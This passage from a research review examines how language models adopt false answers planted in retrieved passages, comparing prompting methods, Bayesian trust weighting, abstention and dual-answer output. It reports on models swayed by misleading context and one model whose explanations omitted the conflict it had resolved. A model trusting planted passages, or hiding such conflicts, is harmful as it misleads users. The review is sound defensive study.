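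A model can adopt fewer false answers without giving many more correct ones. On recent events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the planted answer in 247 cases when Verify replaced Baseline. It declined to answer in 243 of those cases and gave the correct answer in four.

On 552 older questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly under Baseline but gave the planted wrong answer under Verify. With Adversarial-Aware, it answered 546 of them correctly again. The Adversarial-Aware prompt changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point in every model. The models still had the knowledge, and a different instruction was enough to bring it out. But a rule that favours memory works well here because the questions are about past events that the model learned about in training. A harder test would use facts that have changed, where the model remembers an old answer and the passage correctly gives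 the new one.

A small follow-up suggests that asking for an explanation may not reveal the problem. Lai and Huang selected 31 recent questions on which o4-mini had changed a correct answer under Verify. They prompted it to state its own knowledge, compare that with the passage, and answer. It gave the false answer in 27 cases, and its responses did not mention its earlier answer or a conflict.

### Does it help to answer first?

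Knowledge-Anchor is the prompt most like answer-extract-compare, and it performed poorly. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini adopted 84.1% of the false answers with Knowledge-Anchor, compared with 82.3% with Baseline and 75.2% with Adversarial-Aware.

This is a weak test of answering first. Asking for the model's own answer can protect that answer only if it has one, and o4-mini could answer only 10.0% of the recent questions without a passage. If that rate holds for these 902 questions, it could answer about 90 of them. For the rest, its instructions were to use the passage carefully. The difference from Baseline was about 16 questions. The passage was also in view from the start, and the model was instructed to output only its final answer, so any earlier answer existed only in its hidden reasoning. The older events would have been a better test, since o4-mini could answer 1,139 of those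 1,825 questions without a passage, but Lai and Huang did not try Knowledge-Anchor on them.

The two-turn experiment by Jeripity Venkata (section 4) is a more thorough test, because it used mostly stable facts and included a version in which the model had not answered earlier. Given only a false sentence and a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Answering in an earlier turn lowered these rates by about 14 percentage points for Claude and GPT-5.5, but by less than two for Gemini.

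Only the two-turn version included a statement that a new source disagreed, so some of the improvement may come from that statement. When a single message quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer without the statement, the model gave the false answer almost exactly as often as with no earlier answer. The model's prior knowledge of the fact also mattered. In the two-turn version, Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer to 84.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about popular ones.

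### When to trust the passage and when to trust memory

A fixed preference for either source works only if that source is usually right. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this by asking the same questions with different sets of facts from Wikidata, an open database. One set contained the right answer, one had lost a fact needed to reach it, one gave a wrong answer, and one gave both a right and a wrong answer. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

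| Method | Approach | Right | Fact missing | Wrong | Right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | May use both sources | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| FaithfulRAG | Passage first | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 |
| Astute RAG | Memory first | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead | Memory only | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Pham and Tran's system | Weighs both | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

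The methods that did well with right passages did terribly with wrong ones, and the memory-first methods avoided that loss by giving up much of the benefit of right passages. If a share *π* of the passages is right and the rest are wrong, a fixed method scores

*S*(*π*) = *π* × (score with right passages) + (1 − *π*) × (score with wrong passages)

By this linear formula, the plain prompt beats Astute RAG only when more than about 65% of the passages are right. A developer who doesn't know how reliable the passages are cannot tell which method to choose.

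Pham and Tran use Bayes' rule to show what else the choice depends on. Once the passage and the model disagree, the odds that the passage is the one that is right are

odds = (share of conflicts where the passage is right / share where the model is right) × (probability of the evidence if the passage is right / probability of the evidence if the model is right)

Suppose the passage is right in 60% of conflicts, the model in 30%, and neither in the remaining 10%. The odds are then two to one in favor of the passage. A correct flag doesn't change these odds, because it appears in every conflict, whichever side is right. Only evidence that is more likely when one side is right than when the other is can change them, such as the model giving the same answer every time it is asked.

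The size of the disagreement may not help either. AdaCAD, a method for choosing a model's next word, gives the passage more weight when the passage shifts the model's predictions more. With wrong passages, the average shift in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.345 when the model's own answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. This comparison leaves out cases where the passage is right and the model is wrong. Still, giving a wrong passage more weight does harm. On wrong passages about questions that Llama could answer alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the plain prompt, with which the model mostly refused to answer.

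Pham and Tran's system collects better evidence of what the model itself knows. It asks the model six times for short notes that confirm, contradict or add to the facts in the passage, and gives more confidence to notes that recur. A small trained program then chooses an answer or refuses, using a value for *π* that the developer sets. The notes bring out the model's own knowledge even though it sees the passage while writing them. On questions Qwen could answer without a passage, it was correct 8.2% of the time when given a wrong passage and a plain prompt, and 67.0% with the notes. For Llama, the figures were 12.0% and 32.2%. Without the notes, the system did no better than the plain prompt, so the extra calls alone do not explain the gain.

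Many of the wrong facts were easy to spot, however. In 101 of 675 cases, the wrong answer was George Washington, regardless of the question. Excluding those cases did not change Qwen's score. The system did less well on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain errors, it scored −29.1 with Llama. GenRead scored higher, at −9.5, by ignoring the documents and refusing to answer 62% of the questions. Consulting the model's memory also does not help when that memory is often wrong. On questions about housing law, most of which the model got wrong on its own, Qwen scored 2.0 with the system and 11.4 with the plain prompt.

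### Refusing to answer

A cautious developer might have the system refuse whenever it finds a conflict. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tried this with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The system gets one answer with the passages and another, in a separate call, without them. It refuses if the model is fairly confident in the second answer and the two answers share too few words.

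With an ordinary instruction to refuse when the passages are insufficient, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. Having them reason about sufficiency first lowered this only to 37.8%. Comparing the two answers lowered it to 13.3%, but with good passages, the system also refused 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly before.

Many of those refusals probably followed real conflicts in which the passage was right, since the models' answers from memory were correct only 12.0% of the time on the questions used for the misleading test. Others must come from the word comparison, which flags some synonyms as conflicts. Setiawan also tried an entailment model (section 5) that checks each passage against the answer from memory. It let through 14.0% of misleading passages, about as many as the word comparison, and reduced unnecessary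 refusals to 31.0%.

### Showing both answers

A system can give the user both the passage's answer and the model's own, instead of silently choosing one or refusing to answer. Pham and Tran have their model write one or two sentences in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y", with wording such as "I believe" to indicate its confidence. The system still picks a final answer when a task needs one.

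When the passage was wrong, Qwen reported a conflict in 76.9% of cases and Llama in 45.6%. The correct answer appeared in Qwen's output 63.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the plain prompt. For Llama, the figures were 42.7% and 9.6%. Seeing the correct answer alongside the wrong one gives a user a reason to look for another source.

With Qwen, wrong answers without a warning fell from 69.2% to 11.1% of cases. Most of this 58-point drop came from better answers, as the system was wrong in roughly 22% of cases altogether. About half of those wrong answers carried a warning, which accounts for the other 11 points or so.

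When the passage was right, Qwen reported a conflict in 12.7% of cases and Llama in 14.2%. If 20 of 1,000 passages were wrong, Qwen would flag about 15 of those and 124 of the right ones. Some of those 124 must be real conflicts in which the model's memory is wrong, although Pham and Tran call them false alarms. Qwen answered 44.6% of the questions wrongly without a passage, so a detector that compared every closed-book answer with the passage would probably flag many more right passages. The flag therefore seems to miss many conflicts in which the passage is right, which makes it a poor conflict detector but a less annoying warning.

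Pham and Tran measured only what the output contained and did not run a user study. People who see two answers might check the passage, or they might pick the answer they already believed.
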